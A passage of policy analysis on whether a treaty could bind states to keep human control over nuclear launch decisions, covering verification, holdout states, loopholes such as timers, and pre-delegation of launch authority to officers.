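A treaty could make the pledges on human control legally binding. States would lose little by signing, since none is known to want an automatic launch system for its own sake. A new government would also find a treaty harder to drop than a policy statement. Sanctions agreed in advance, as Schwartz and Horowitz propose, would give the treaty some force even against states that had not signed it.

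The difficulty of verifying compliance, the usual objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons, matters less for systems meant to make a threat credible, because the evidence that convinces an adversary would also show that the state had broken the treaty. An aggressor who announced an automatic threat over conquered territory would face sanctions whether or not the machine was real.

A secret system built for survival would be much harder to detect. A version of Perimeter without its last human step would look the same from outside, and its owner would have strong reason to keep the change secret. Inspectors would need access to command posts that governments hide so that nobody can target them.

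The states most likely to be tempted to give up human control may also refuse to sign a pledge to keep it. Russia has not joined the existing pledges, and North Korea's law conflicts with them. The wording would also have to cover simple fixed rules, not just artificial intelligence, or a state could replace human control with a timer and still comply.

Even a well-drafted ban would not affect pre-delegation. Officers in North Korea could still hold sealed orders to launch if they lost Kim, and Pakistan could still send weapons to commanders at the front, because in both cases a human would make the final decision. A ban could cover these arrangements only by restricting which people may decide, and nuclear-armed states that fear decapitation would probably resist such a restriction much more strongly than a ban on machines.
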